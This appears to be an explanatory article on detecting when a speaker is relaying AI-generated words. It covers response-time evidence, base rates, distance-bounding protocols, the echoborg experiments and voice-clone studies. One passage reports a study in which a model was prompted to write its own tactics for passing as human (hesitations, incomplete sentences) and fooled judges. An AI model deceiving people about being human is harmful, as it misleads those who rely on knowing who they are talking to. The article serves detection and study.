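# Verifying that the human you are talking to is not relaying an AI

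## Three things to verify: a human, an identity and the source of the words

Anyone who deals with people at a distance has to decide how far to trust that they are talking to a human, and that this human is speaking for themselves. For a long time this was mostly a problem for websites, which kept out many automated accounts with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read and programs could not. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes AI systems that now solve these puzzles. AI can also imitate a colleague's face on a video call, or write the answers that a real person reads out in a job interview, so the problem has moved from website sign-ups to conversations.

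Three cases show the range of the problem. In early 2024, an employee of the design firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes (synthetic likenesses) of the firm's chief financial officer and other staff, then sent $25.6 million to fraudsters (Fortune, 2024). In the second, an everyday case, an anonymous account argues about politics on a forum, and no reader can tell whether a person or a program runs it. The third comes from *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026). Cristina Flaschen, the founder of a software company, was interviewing a candidate who struggled to say anything about his own résumé, including the company he had supposedly co-founded. Then she noticed AI-generated text reflected in his glasses.

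Each case turns on a different question:

1. Is a live human present?
2. Is it the person claimed?
3. Are the words that person's own?

Flaschen had a live man on camera, but she couldn't tell from that who was composing his answers. A live person can also use a video filter to show someone else's face. Fortune (2025) describes a job applicant who refused when his interviewer asked him to hold a hand in front of his face. The interviewer suspected a filter that the hand would have disrupted. If the interviewer was right, there was a live person on the call, but he was not the man on the screen.

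Adler and colleagues imagine the opposite of Flaschen's candidate: many AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written. A detector of AI text would find nothing, but the people the accounts pretend to be do not exist, and a program decides what to spread. Some people who have lost fluent speech now talk through an AI-generated voice, so a synthetic voice does not always mean deceit. A test for synthetic audio would correctly flag such a speaker, even though the person is present, is who they say they are, and chose the words.

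Verifying someone's identity also verifies that a human is present, provided the verifier has established that the named person is there at that moment. But verifiers often establish only that an account or phone number belongs to that person, and a program may be operating it.

Not every setting requires all three checks. A forum that wants to keep bots out needs to know that a person is behind each account, and Adler and colleagues object to checks that also collect the person's identity, such as a selfie with a driving licence. They propose a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a single real person without giving a name. A bank also needs the person's name, and an examiner needs both the name and the source of the answers.

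The main methods of checking differ in the same way:

| Method | Live human present? | The person claimed? | Their own words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Response time | Little | No | Some evidence |
| Tests for a synthetic face or voice | Yes | Partly: they can expose a disguise | No |
| Confirmation through a second channel, such as a stored phone number | Yes, if the person answers | Yes | No, only that the person stands behind the request |
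| Personhood credential | Shows that a person holds it | No, by design | No |
| Analysis of the answers | Indirectly | Rarely | Some evidence |
| Control of the room | Yes, in person | Yes, with an identity check | As far as the control reaches |

The last column is the problem. Calling the finance director on a stored number can confirm that the director asked for the transfer, but not whether the director's reasons for it came from a chatbot. In that setting, though, nobody may need to know.

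### Speaker, source and relay

The *verifier* is the person or organisation trying to find out who or what is on the other side. The *speaker* is the person the verifier hears or sees, and the *source* is whoever or whatever composes the words. A *relay* is a person who passes on, as their own, words or decisions that an AI supplies during the exchange.

In ordinary conversation, the speaker is also the source of the words, but some improvised theatre separates them. *Improbotics* (2018), an account of improvised theatre with AI, describes performers who receive their lines through headphones. One, the Puppet, speaks what a human operator types. Another, the Cyborg, speaks what a chatbot trained on film subtitles generates after an operator types in a line of context. Both performers hear their lines in the same computer-generated voice, so the lines reach them in the same way whether the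 source is a human or a program. The Cyborg is still not a relay, because the show is open about the arrangement and the audience isn't meant to think the lines are the performer's own.

The definition also leaves out human prompters, who can look the same to a verifier. Legal Futures, in *High Court*, recounts how Laimonas Jakstys gave evidence in an English court in January 2026 while wearing smart glasses. He paused a good deal before replying. Both the opposing barrister and the interpreter beside Jakstys heard interference coming from around him. After the judge had him take the glasses off, a voice began playing aloud from the phone in his jacket. Jakstys said he thought ChatGPT had caused it, but the judge did not believe him and found that someone had been coaching him over a call. The pauses alone could not have shown whether an AI or a person was prompting him.

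### Degrees of help

Help from an AI varies in how much of the content the AI supplies and when. In the mildest case, a person prepares beforehand, perhaps by asking a chatbot for likely questions and rehearsing the answers, and then talks unaided. *Live assistance* begins when AI output reaches the speaker during the conversation. The output may be a single hint, such as a name or keyword that the speaker works into their own sentence, or a drafted answer that the speaker paraphrases. In the most extreme case, the speaker reads a script word for word and contributes little more than a face and a voice.

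These degrees leave different traces. Someone reading a script has to wait for it, look at it and use its phrasing, while someone given a one-word hint does hardly any of that. Preparing with an AI beforehand leaves no trace in the conversation except a better answer than the person would have given without it.

English law lets a witness prepare by learning how a courtroom works but forbids coaching on the evidence, because even an honest witness may shift the emphasis towards what seems a better account. In the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), an English rape case, a download of the complainant's phone turned up two documents containing a summary of what the complainant remembered and 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. The defence did not accept this and thought a real person might have written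 the material, so the source was in dispute even though the full text was available.

The trial judge stopped the case as incurably unfair. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, partly because the complainant's main account came from a police interview that apparently took place long before the AI preparation. The court's other reason, which matters more for verification, was that the jury could read a record of everything the AI had supplied. Coaching normally happens in private, and a record like this removes most of the guesswork.

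How much help is acceptable depends on what the listener is relying on. On a translated call, a program may produce every word the listener hears, which is fine as long as the meaning comes from the speaker. The recipient of a dictated email relies on the sender having meant it and sent it, even if someone else edited the sentences. An examination mark is meant to show what a candidate can do under stated conditions, so if the rules exclude help, a single hint can make the mark invalid.

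Sworn testimony is even stricter, since the court wants the witness's own memory and the rule also covers preparation. *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, quotes the civil version of the principle, which is that evidence should be the witness's "honest and independent recollection, expressed in his own words". Another firm, Reed Smith, warns that once AI has helped produce a written statement, a court may be unable to separate cosmetic help from substantive influence. Yet Jakstys was allowed an interpreter, who sat beside him throughout. The court heard his answers in the interpreter's words, and nobody objected, because the interpreter worked openly and was there to translate his answers, not to supply them.

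Employers have no settled rule on AI use in job interviews. Amazon and Google disqualify candidates whom they find using AI, according to Rumage, while Meta is trying out a coding interview that includes an AI assistant. Flaschen allows AI in her company's in-person coding test, as long as candidates can explain their thinking and debug the code. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, proposes building the assessment from the job's actual tasks and letting candidates use their normal tools. Much of what another employer would call cheating would then be an ordinary part of the work. More employers now tell candidates what they allow. In a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, a British body for graduate recruiters, ISE (2026) found that 82% give candidates guidance on acceptable AI use, up from 55% a year earlier. If an employer hasn't stated a rule, detecting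 that a candidate had help doesn't show that the candidate broke one.

### What a test's error rates mean

Any test for relaying can miss relays or wrongly flag honest people. The *detection rate* is the share of relays that the test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest people that it flags. Either rate is nearly useless without the other, since a test that flags everybody has a detection rate of 100%.

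Most tests produce a score, such as the seconds of delay before an answer, and the verifier chooses the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more relays and accuses more honest people. Two further measures describe a test without fixing the threshold:

- *AUC* is the chance that the test scores a random cheating case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.
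- *d′* (d-prime) is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. At zero the averages coincide.

If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ converts to AUC by the formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 1 then corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92.

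Now take an invented test that catches 90% of relays and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. On the bell-curve assumption its d′ is about 2.9 and its AUC about 0.98, which looks excellent. Suppose 1,000 people take it:

| | If 20% relay | If 2% relay |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and honest people | 200 and 800 | 20 and 980 |
| Relays flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Honest people flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Flags that are right | 180 of 220 (82%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |

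Both columns use the same test but different base rates, meaning the share of people who relay. When relaying is rare enough, the honest people wrongly flagged outnumber the relayers caught, even if the test flags only a small fraction of honest people and catches nearly all relayers.

A quick way to do this sum for any test is to divide the detection rate by the false positive rate, here 90/5 = 18, and multiply the prior odds by the result. Odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, a probability of 82%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, or 27%.

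A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more relays. If the verifier allows only 1% false positives, the same bell curves give a detection rate of about 73%. At the 2% base rate, roughly 60% of flags are then right, but more than a quarter of the relays go undetected.

Adding a second test multiplies the odds again, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The signs that interviewers look for probably aren't independent in this way. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports three that Chris Morrow, a Manchester recruiter, looks for: a delay, a filler such as "That's a good question", and oddly formal language. The article adds that pauses and formality also occur naturally. A nervous honest candidate may well show all three signs at once, so seeing all three can be little more evidence than seeing one. Morrow's agency tends to end the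 interview when it thinks it has caught someone, which leaves no chance to check further.

The base rate is usually a guess. Rumage cites a 2025 study by Blind, an anonymous networking app, in which 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI during job interviews. That would put interviews in the left-hand column, if the app's respondents resemble other candidates and admit to what they do. Other figures count employers or recruiters rather than candidates. Tech Times UK reports that 66% of respondents to the graduate recruiters' survey had seen at least one graduate misuse AI in an interview, but a firm that interviews hundreds of people is counted even if it has seen only one case. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) covers a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they took for AI. This suggests that wrongful rejection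 is widespread among recruiters, but a false positive rate would require knowing how many honest candidates they had judged.

Even modest rates affect many people when a recruiter conducts hundreds of interviews. *Recruiter reveals broken Zoom interview etiquette* (Lichtenberg, 2026) profiles Sara Nibler, a recruiter who conducts more than 600 a year. If 2% of 600 candidates were relaying an AI and Nibler used the invented test, it would catch about 11 of the 12 relays and wrongly flag 29 honest people each year.

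## How an AI's words reach a live speaker, and the delay this adds

Someone relaying an AI can't answer until the program has received the question, produced some words and passed them on. Recruiters listen for pauses because of this delay. Whether a pause suggests that someone is relaying an AI depends on how long people take to answer without help.

In ordinary conversation, people reply almost immediately. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds between the end of the question and the start of the reply. Averages by language ranged from almost zero in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish. Planning even one word takes about 0.6 seconds, so people must start preparing a reply before the other person has finished.

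A two-second delay would stand out in the answer to a simple question like "Are you coming tonight?", but few people need an AI to answer one. They might want help with questions that take thought, and honest people pause before answering those too.

### From the question to the spoken answer

First, a microphone picks up the question. On a video call, the question is already a digital signal on the speaker's computer, so capturing it takes almost no time. In person, a phone or a pair of glasses has to separate the voice from the background noise.

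Most systems then turn the speech into text. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for an assistant that whispers prompts of one to three words into the user's ear during a conversation. The assistant's speech recogniser takes in sound in chunks of just under a second and processes each one in about 0.02 seconds, so nearly all the delay at this step comes from waiting for a chunk to fill.

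The program also has to detect when the question is over. People do this by predicting how a sentence will end. A simple program waits for a silence, and a half-second wait is already more than twice the normal gap between turns. In LlamaPIE, a small language model runs throughout the conversation and checks at each silence whether the user seems to need help. If so, a larger model writes the prompt.

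The larger model produces about 14 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, a three-word prompt for the speaker takes a fraction of a second, and a 100-word answer would take around nine seconds. People talk at two or three words a second, slower than the text arrives, so the speaker can start as soon as the first usable words appear, and only the wait for those words lengthens the pause.

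The AI's words can reach the speaker on the screen that shows the call, on a second device, through an earpiece or in the display of smart glasses. Text lets the speaker take in a whole line at a glance and look ahead, but looking at it can give them away, as Flaschen's candidate showed. Sound leaves the eyes free, but it arrives one word at a time and competes with the other person's voice. A typical two-word prompt in Chen and colleagues' training dialogues lasts about 0.7 seconds.

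A person can repeat an AI's words aloud with very little delay. In *speech shadowing*, a technique from psychology, a person repeats what they hear through an earpiece while they are still hearing it. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) cites experiments in which people shadowed their own language only a few hundred milliseconds behind the source. A practised shadower can also match gestures to the words, such as shaking their head on "no".

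Shadowing is fast because the shadower makes no choices. A speaker who receives a hint has to build a sentence around it, and one who receives a suggestion has to decide whether to use it. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 people conducted practice research interviews while an assistant suggested follow-up questions on screen. They could dismiss a poor suggestion at once, but a good one took more effort because they had to weigh it against the question they were already planning to ask.

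### Measured delays

Corti and Gillespie timed a complete but slow relay in their study of echoborgs, people who speak aloud, in real time, words that a computer program chooses. They considered the speech recognition of the time too slow and inaccurate, so a researcher in the next room listened through a hidden microphone, typed what the participant said into a chatbot and read the chatbot's reply into the echoborg's earpiece.

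In four randomly selected conversations, the echoborg began replying an average of 5.15 seconds after the participant stopped talking, with a standard deviation of 3.04 seconds. In a later experiment with three chatbots, two conversations with each gave averages between 3.96 and 5.95 seconds. These samples are tiny, but if shadowing takes only a few hundred milliseconds, most of the delay must have come from the typing, the chatbot and the reading aloud.

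Voice models have been able to respond at roughly the pace of human conversation since 2024. ChatGPT's early voice mode chained separate models for transcription, text and speech, and OpenAI reported average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single model that takes in and produces sound, and reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds. Moshi, a voice model that Défossez and colleagues published the same year, processes incoming speech while producing its own, with a delay of about 0.2 seconds.

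A working system is slower, because it also has to send data over a network and detect when the user has stopped talking. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built a reading assistant from a GPT-4o voice model and glasses that track what the wearer is looking at. Speech round trips usually took under 2 seconds. The full pipeline, from a glance at a word to an available answer, averaged 4.1 seconds because it included interpreting the video. A relay that only passes on a spoken question would probably take closer to 2 seconds, while one that also captures a coding problem from a screen might take closer to 4.

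Liu and colleagues' assistant took an average of 3.3 seconds to generate keywords on request, and 1.9 seconds to generate full questions that appeared automatically. Neither figure includes the time to read the suggestion. The interviewers found even these waits awkward, and one pointed out that the interviewee didn't know there was anything to wait for. Sometimes the conversation had moved on before the suggestion arrived.

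Chen and colleagues provide the most useful measurements here because they timed the speaker's answer itself, with and without help. Fifteen people had three to five minutes to memorise a text on a topic such as quantum mechanics or the life of a fictional person. They then answered three questions about it in a casual conversation. The researchers measured the delay until the real answer began, so any filler at the start counted as part of it.

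| Help during the conversation | Average delay | SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 s | 2.28 s |
| Whispered prompts from LlamaPIE | 4.89 s | 3.55 s |
| GPT-4o by voice (five people only) | 11.67 s | 9.27 s |
| GPT-4o in a web browser | 13.38 s | 10.23 s |

LlamaPIE's whispered prompts raised the share of correct answers from 37% to 87% and added 1.6 seconds of delay. Using GPT-4o in the browser gave similar accuracy (89%) but took ten seconds longer than answering without help. Users probably spent much of that time phrasing and entering a question, which LlamaPIE doesn't require. The comparison is imperfect because everyone did the unaided conversation first and nobody had a reason to conceal the help. People who used such a system every week might well be faster.

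A relayed answer starts roughly one second after the question at the earliest: half a second to detect the end of the question, a third of a second for a voice model to respond, and a few hundred milliseconds for the speaker to start repeating the words. That is five times the usual gap in small talk, but much less than the 3.29 seconds that Chen and colleagues' participants took with no help. A relayed answer could therefore sound slow after an easy question and normal after a hard one.

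### Relays in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied relays since the 1980s and found a way to detect some of them by timing alone. They usually explain the problem with a story from John Conway's *On Numbers and Games* (1976), now known as the chess grandmaster problem. A child who barely knows the rules plays two grandmasters at the same time, taking White against one and Black against the other. She copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so in effect they play each other, and she either beats one or draws with both. Studying her moves would not expose her, because a grandmaster chose every one.

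Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio (1987), in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, applied the same trick to electronic identity checks, in which a card proves whose it is by answering random challenges with a secret key that never leaves the card. Suppose the cardholder pays for a meal in a restaurant that criminals own. While the card is in the restaurant's reader, an accomplice is buying diamonds at a jeweller's. The accomplice forwards the jeweller's challenges to the restaurant and relays the card's answers to the jeweller. The jeweller sees a valid card, and the cardholder unknowingly pays for the diamonds.

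This attack became known as *mafia fraud*. Thieves use the same method on keyless cars, passing radio signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house. Stronger encryption does not help, because the responses come from the genuine key.

The relayed signal does have to travel further, however. Brands and Chaum (1993), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, turned this into a test. The verifier sends the card one random bit (a 0 or a 1) and starts a clock. The card must immediately return a bit that depends on both the challenge and a secret. No signal can travel faster than light, whose speed is written *c*, so the time on the clock limits how far away the card can be:

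distance ≤ c × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

The travel time is divided by two because the signal goes out and back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so each extra nanosecond adds 15 cm to the card's maximum possible distance. If a reply arrives after 120 nanoseconds and the card needs 100 for processing, the card is at most 3 metres away. An accomplice standing nearby could reply in time by guessing, but each guess has an even chance of being right, so the chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is about one in a million.

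The formula gives only a maximum distance. A fast reply proves that the card is near, while a slow one could come from a distant card or from a nearby card that took longer than usual.

In 1988 Desmedt described *terrorist fraud*, a variant of mafia fraud in which the legitimate party is a willing helper rather than a victim. For example, a citizen with a valid electronic passport might help a terrorist answer the challenges at a border. Brands and Chaum's test doesn't prevent this, because the citizen can keep the main key and give the terrorist only the secret bits needed to reply on time in that session. Some later protocols deter such help by linking the session's secrets to the key, so that anyone who gives an accomplice enough to pass also enables the accomplice to impersonate them permanently.

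### Why the method does not carry over to conversation

Someone who relays an AI is closer to the helper in terrorist fraud than to the victim in mafia fraud, because the speaker is a real person, often the one they claim to be, who cooperates with an outside source. This is only an analogy, though, and the protection that works for cards is mostly ineffective for people.

The source of the words can be close to the speaker. LlamaPIE's language and speech models all ran on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, which could sit in the speaker's bag, so measuring the distance to the source would reveal nothing unusual. The deterrent against terrorist fraud wouldn't work here either, because a speaker can accept an AI's answer without giving up anything like a key.

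The bigger obstacle is the processing time in the formula. A card's processing time is short and predictable, but a person answering without help may take one second on one question and six on the next. If the verifier misjudges the processing time by a nanosecond, the calculated distance is wrong by 15 cm, and an error of one second makes it wrong by 150,000 km.

The chess story has the same weakness. If the grandmasters had agreed to make each move exactly one minute after the opponent's, they would see on the clock the extra time the child needed to carry moves between the boards. Since they may think for as long as they like, neither can tell her delay from an opponent's thinking time.

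A verifier could remove most of the thinking time by asking only questions that need no thought, such as the speaker's name or what they had for breakfast, but any speaker, honest or not, can answer those without an AI. On the questions that matter, a verifier can at most compare the speaker's delays with what is normal.

### How much a pause reveals

An invented example shows how much a listener can learn from the delays. Suppose honest speakers take 2.5 seconds on average to begin answering a certain kind of question, and speakers with live assistance take 4.0 seconds. In each group, the delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds.

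The averages are 1.5 seconds, or one standard deviation, apart, so d′ = 1 and AUC = 0.76 for a single answer. With a threshold of 3.25 seconds, halfway between the averages, the verifier would catch 69% of assisted answers and wrongly flag 31% of honest ones.

Averaging several answers helps if they vary independently, because the SD of the mean of *n* answers is then the SD of a single answer divided by √n. With nine answers, the SD falls from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds while the gap between the groups stays at 1.5 seconds, so d′ = 3 and AUC = 0.98. The same threshold now catches 93% of assisted speakers and flags 7% of honest ones. If 2% of speakers are assisted, though, 78% of those flagged would still be honest.

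Chen and colleagues' data suggest that the example overstates how well delays reveal relaying. Their whispered prompts added 1.6 seconds, about as much as in the example, but the delays varied much more. Assuming a bell curve, their means and SDs give an AUC of only about 0.65 for a single answer. For GPT-4o in a browser, the AUC is about 0.83. Both figures are rough because delays can't be negative and such large SDs imply that a few answers took very long.

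Independence is an even less realistic assumption. People who habitually speak slowly, use a second language, stammer or hear poorly tend to be late with every answer. Averaging cancels variation between answers but can't cancel a delay present in all of them, so more answers only give a more precise measure of how slow the person is.

To put a number on this, keep the total SD at 1.5 seconds but suppose that people also differ in their habitual pace, with an SD of 1 second. The rest of the variation, an SD of about 1.1 seconds, still changes from answer to answer. The AUC then behaves very differently:

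| Answers averaged | AUC if delays are independent | AUC if people differ in habitual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With differences in pace, even an endless interview would leave the verifier with an AUC of 0.86.

A poor connection has a similar effect. The verifier hears the speaker's own delay plus the time the question and answer spend in transit. If a bad line adds a second to every exchange, an honest speaker with an average delay of 2.5 seconds appears to take 3.5, which is past the threshold. Software can measure the network delay separately and subtract it, but it has no comparable way to measure how fast someone thinks.

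A better approach is to compare a speaker's response times with the same person's unaided times. This removes the effect of the person's usual pace, and of the connection if it stays the same. In the example, comparing nine unaided answers with nine suspect ones would bring the AUC back to about 0.98. But the verifier has to be sure that the first nine were unaided, and the two sets of questions have to be equally hard, because an honest speaker also takes longer on harder questions.

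### A remote worker's slow keystrokes

Timing is more useful when the measured delay doesn't include time to think. In late 2025 Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, described such a case to Bloomberg. A staffing agency had supplied Amazon with an administrator who supposedly lived in Arizona, and Amazon had sent a laptop there. According to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, the worker's keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers, when a few dozen would have been normal. A North Korean was controlling the laptop from abroad, so each keystroke had to travel to Arizona before going on to Amazon.

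Accounts differ on how much the lag contributed to the worker's detection. Underhill (2025), in *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*, writes that the delay "was all it took" to find the worker, and heise also says the lag raised the alarm. According to PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff*, monitoring software on the laptop first reported unusual behaviour, and the lag attracted much attention only after that. Investigators found that someone was controlling the machine remotely but could initially trace the connection only as far as China. They eventually identified the worker as North Korean from the résumé.

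PC Gamer's version fits the physics better. A signal travelling at the speed of light could cover 33,000 km in 110 milliseconds, most of the way around the Earth, yet a bad connection inside Arizona could cause the same delay. As with the cards, a long delay could only raise suspicion, though a short one would have proved that the user was near. Amazon needed other evidence, and it knew that North Korean applicants tend to list the same schools and name former employers abroad that are hard to check. Kell (2025), in *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*, adds that they often put a plus sign before their phone number, which most Americans don't.

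Amazon also had good reason to expect such workers. Schmidt said that the company found this one only because it was looking for North Koreans. By then it had blocked more than 1,800 of their attempts to get jobs. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* that the count has since reached nearly 3,900, and that applicants now use AI to make false work histories harder to spot. That weakens the kind of evidence that settled the 2025 case. None of these accounts gives the number of honest remote workers whose keystrokes lagged as much, so the false positive rate can't be calculated.

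This case resembles terrorist fraud more closely than a relayed conversation does. heise reports that a woman in Arizona set up the laptop at her home and connected it for the distant worker, giving the laptop's user a genuine American location. The lag was evidence of where the user was, and so of whether this was the person Amazon thought it had hired, but not of who composed the work. If someone in Arizona had sat at that laptop and typed in answers from a chatbot on their phone, the keystrokes would have reached Amazon on time.

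## What listeners and viewers notice without tools

People rarely time the answers they get, so someone who wonders whether the other person is speaking for themselves usually has to judge by what they can see and hear. Psychologists began testing the accuracy of such judgments decades before chatbots could hold a decent conversation.

### Speaking another person's words

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had people hold conversations while repeating words that someone else was speaking into their ear. He called such a pair a *cyranoid*, after the title character of the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who tells an inarticulate nobleman what to say to a woman. *A truly human interface* describes one set of pilot studies in which Milgram supplied the words of 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them. None of the teachers sensed that the child wasn't speaking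 freely.

Milgram never published these results. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, the psychologists behind the echoborg studies, later ran fuller versions with a comparison group. Jarrett (2015) describes them in *No one noticed when this man's speech was fed to him*. Forty people each spent ten minutes getting to know a 26-year-old man. He spoke for himself with half of them, and with the rest he repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman in the next room, who could see and hear the conversation. Hardly anyone in either group thought his answers were scripted, and nobody guessed that he was receiving them by radio.

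The second experiment used a pair who were much less alike. Panels of three to five people questioned either a 37-year-old man or a 12-year-old boy about science, literature, history and current affairs. The man and the boy each gave his own answers to some panels and relayed the other's answers to the rest. No panel member voiced any suspicion during the interviews. When asked directly afterwards, one person in 17 in each of the four conditions believed that someone had fed the interviewee his answers. The detection rate and the false positive rate were therefore both about 6%, so a panel member's suspicion did not indicate whether the answers were relayed.

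The panels did notice the weaker answers, but they attributed them to the man. They rated his personality and intelligence lower when he was speaking the boy's words, though they kept asking him equally hard questions.

### Speaking a chatbot's words

Corti and Gillespie then replaced the human source with a chatbot and ran three experiments, all with ten-minute conversations. The first was a *Turing test*, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not tell it from a human in written conversation. Each judge typed messages to two hidden partners, a person and the chatbot Cleverbot, which draws its replies from its past conversations with people online.

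When the replies came back as text, all 21 judges identified the human. Another 20 judges heard the replies spoken by two women sitting side by side, one voicing the person's words and the other Cleverbot's, and 18 identified the human. Both speakers were live people repeating what they heard, and only the source differed, which makes this an unusually good test of relaying. A human voice made Cleverbot seem more human, raising its average rating from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but judges who knew that one partner was a program could still usually identify it from the words.

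In the second experiment, each participant talked to one partner. The researchers said the partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot in their own words, but the words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought a person was imitating a chatbot, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite a speaker. The experiment shows that seeing the speaker makes people more likely to believe the words are that person's own. It can't show how well people distinguish relaying from imitation, because no partner ever imitated a chatbot.

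The third experiment came closest to ordinary life, because participants expected to chat with another participant and nobody mentioned chatbots. The replies came from Cleverbot or one of two prizewinning chatbots, Mitsuku and Rose. Of the 21 people who read the replies, 14 said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a machine. Only 3 of the 20 who heard the replies from a speaker in person said so, despite her long pauses before answering.

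Both groups rated their partner as about equally mechanical, with human-likeness scores of 2.95 out of 10 on the screen and 2.70 in person. So the people in the room noticed that something was wrong, but most of them looked for a human explanation. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that the woman was acting or giving scripted answers. Some thought the study was about shyness or talking to someone with a disability such as autism.

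These 15 people had missed the machine, yet they doubted that the woman was speaking as herself, which is a large part of what a verifier wants to know. The researchers caution that the laboratory setting may have encouraged the suspicion. They also had no group that met an ordinary person speaking freely, so we don't know how many people would have suspected an honest speaker.

A bigger reservation is that the chatbots were poor. Cleverbot had no consistent identity, so the researchers gave it fixed answers to questions about its name, occupation and home town. Neither it nor the other chatbots could keep a conversation on one subject or repair a misunderstanding. Current language models rarely have these problems in a ten-minute chat. The 18 correct judges and the 15 suspicious participants were therefore reacting to far worse chatbots than a relay would use today, and nobody seems to have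 published a repeat of the echoborg experiments with a current model.

### Chat partners

Researchers have repeated the typed half of the first experiment with modern models and got a completely different result. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a 2026 study in which judges took language models for human as often as they did actual humans, provided the models were given the right prompts. Cameron Jones, one of the researchers, attributes the models' success to a human-like tone, directness, humour and fallibility.

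The judges in that study were Americans chatting in English, the language with the most training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because far less written Finnish is available for training and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal language. In an earlier experiment, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

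Thirty-six people took part in the experiment in May 2026. Each typed questions of their own choice and received two answers, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. After each pair, they chose the answer they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. The researchers had the model write its own instructions for passing as human, which included using incomplete sentences, small hesitations and forgotten details. They also had the model match the length of the human's answer.

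In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. The judges did not beat chance, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that they would. But with only 33 verdicts counted, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so the study could have missed a modest ability to spot the model.

One judge asked the respondents what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves, then ignored what the answers said and chose the one with a missing comma and a slangy verb form as the human's. Judges gave colloquial language as a reason in 23 rounds, always as a sign of a human, and they were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Language usually exposes people who pretend to belong to a group, so the judges were relying on a cue that works well against human impostors.

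The researchers scored each of the judges' strategies by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by the total, so 1 means every verdict was right and 0 is what guessing would give. Judging by language, the strategy judges most often tried first, scored −0.35. Judging by signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings, scored 0.14. Looking for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, but with only 24 rounds, that result just missed statistical significance.

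All these judges knew that one of their partners was a machine. In real conversations people often don't consider the possibility, which makes them much worse at recognising AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. In one of them, women chatted by text with either an AI or a human experimenter. Those who knew they might be talking to a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. The study had only 21 participants, but its results are consistent with the echoborg experiments, in which warned judges spotted Cleverbot but most unwarned participants didn't.

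### Cloned and generic voices

Synthetic voices are a separate problem, because a caller's voice may be the only evidence that the caller is human. A synthetic voice can be a *clone*, which imitates a particular person, or a generic voice.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator. About 300 listeners, who were not told that some voices were synthetic, heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two different people with similar voices, so they were not just answering "same person" every time.

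Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, so their false positive rate was about 33%. On the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 and an AUC of about 0.70. If 2% of callers used a cloned voice, a caller judged to be AI would have less than a 4% chance of using one.

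The clips averaged just over five seconds, and listeners did better when clips were longer and when speakers were answering a question instead of reading a sentence aloud. A phone call is longer and more spontaneous, but the listener is then thinking about what the other person wants, not about how they sound.

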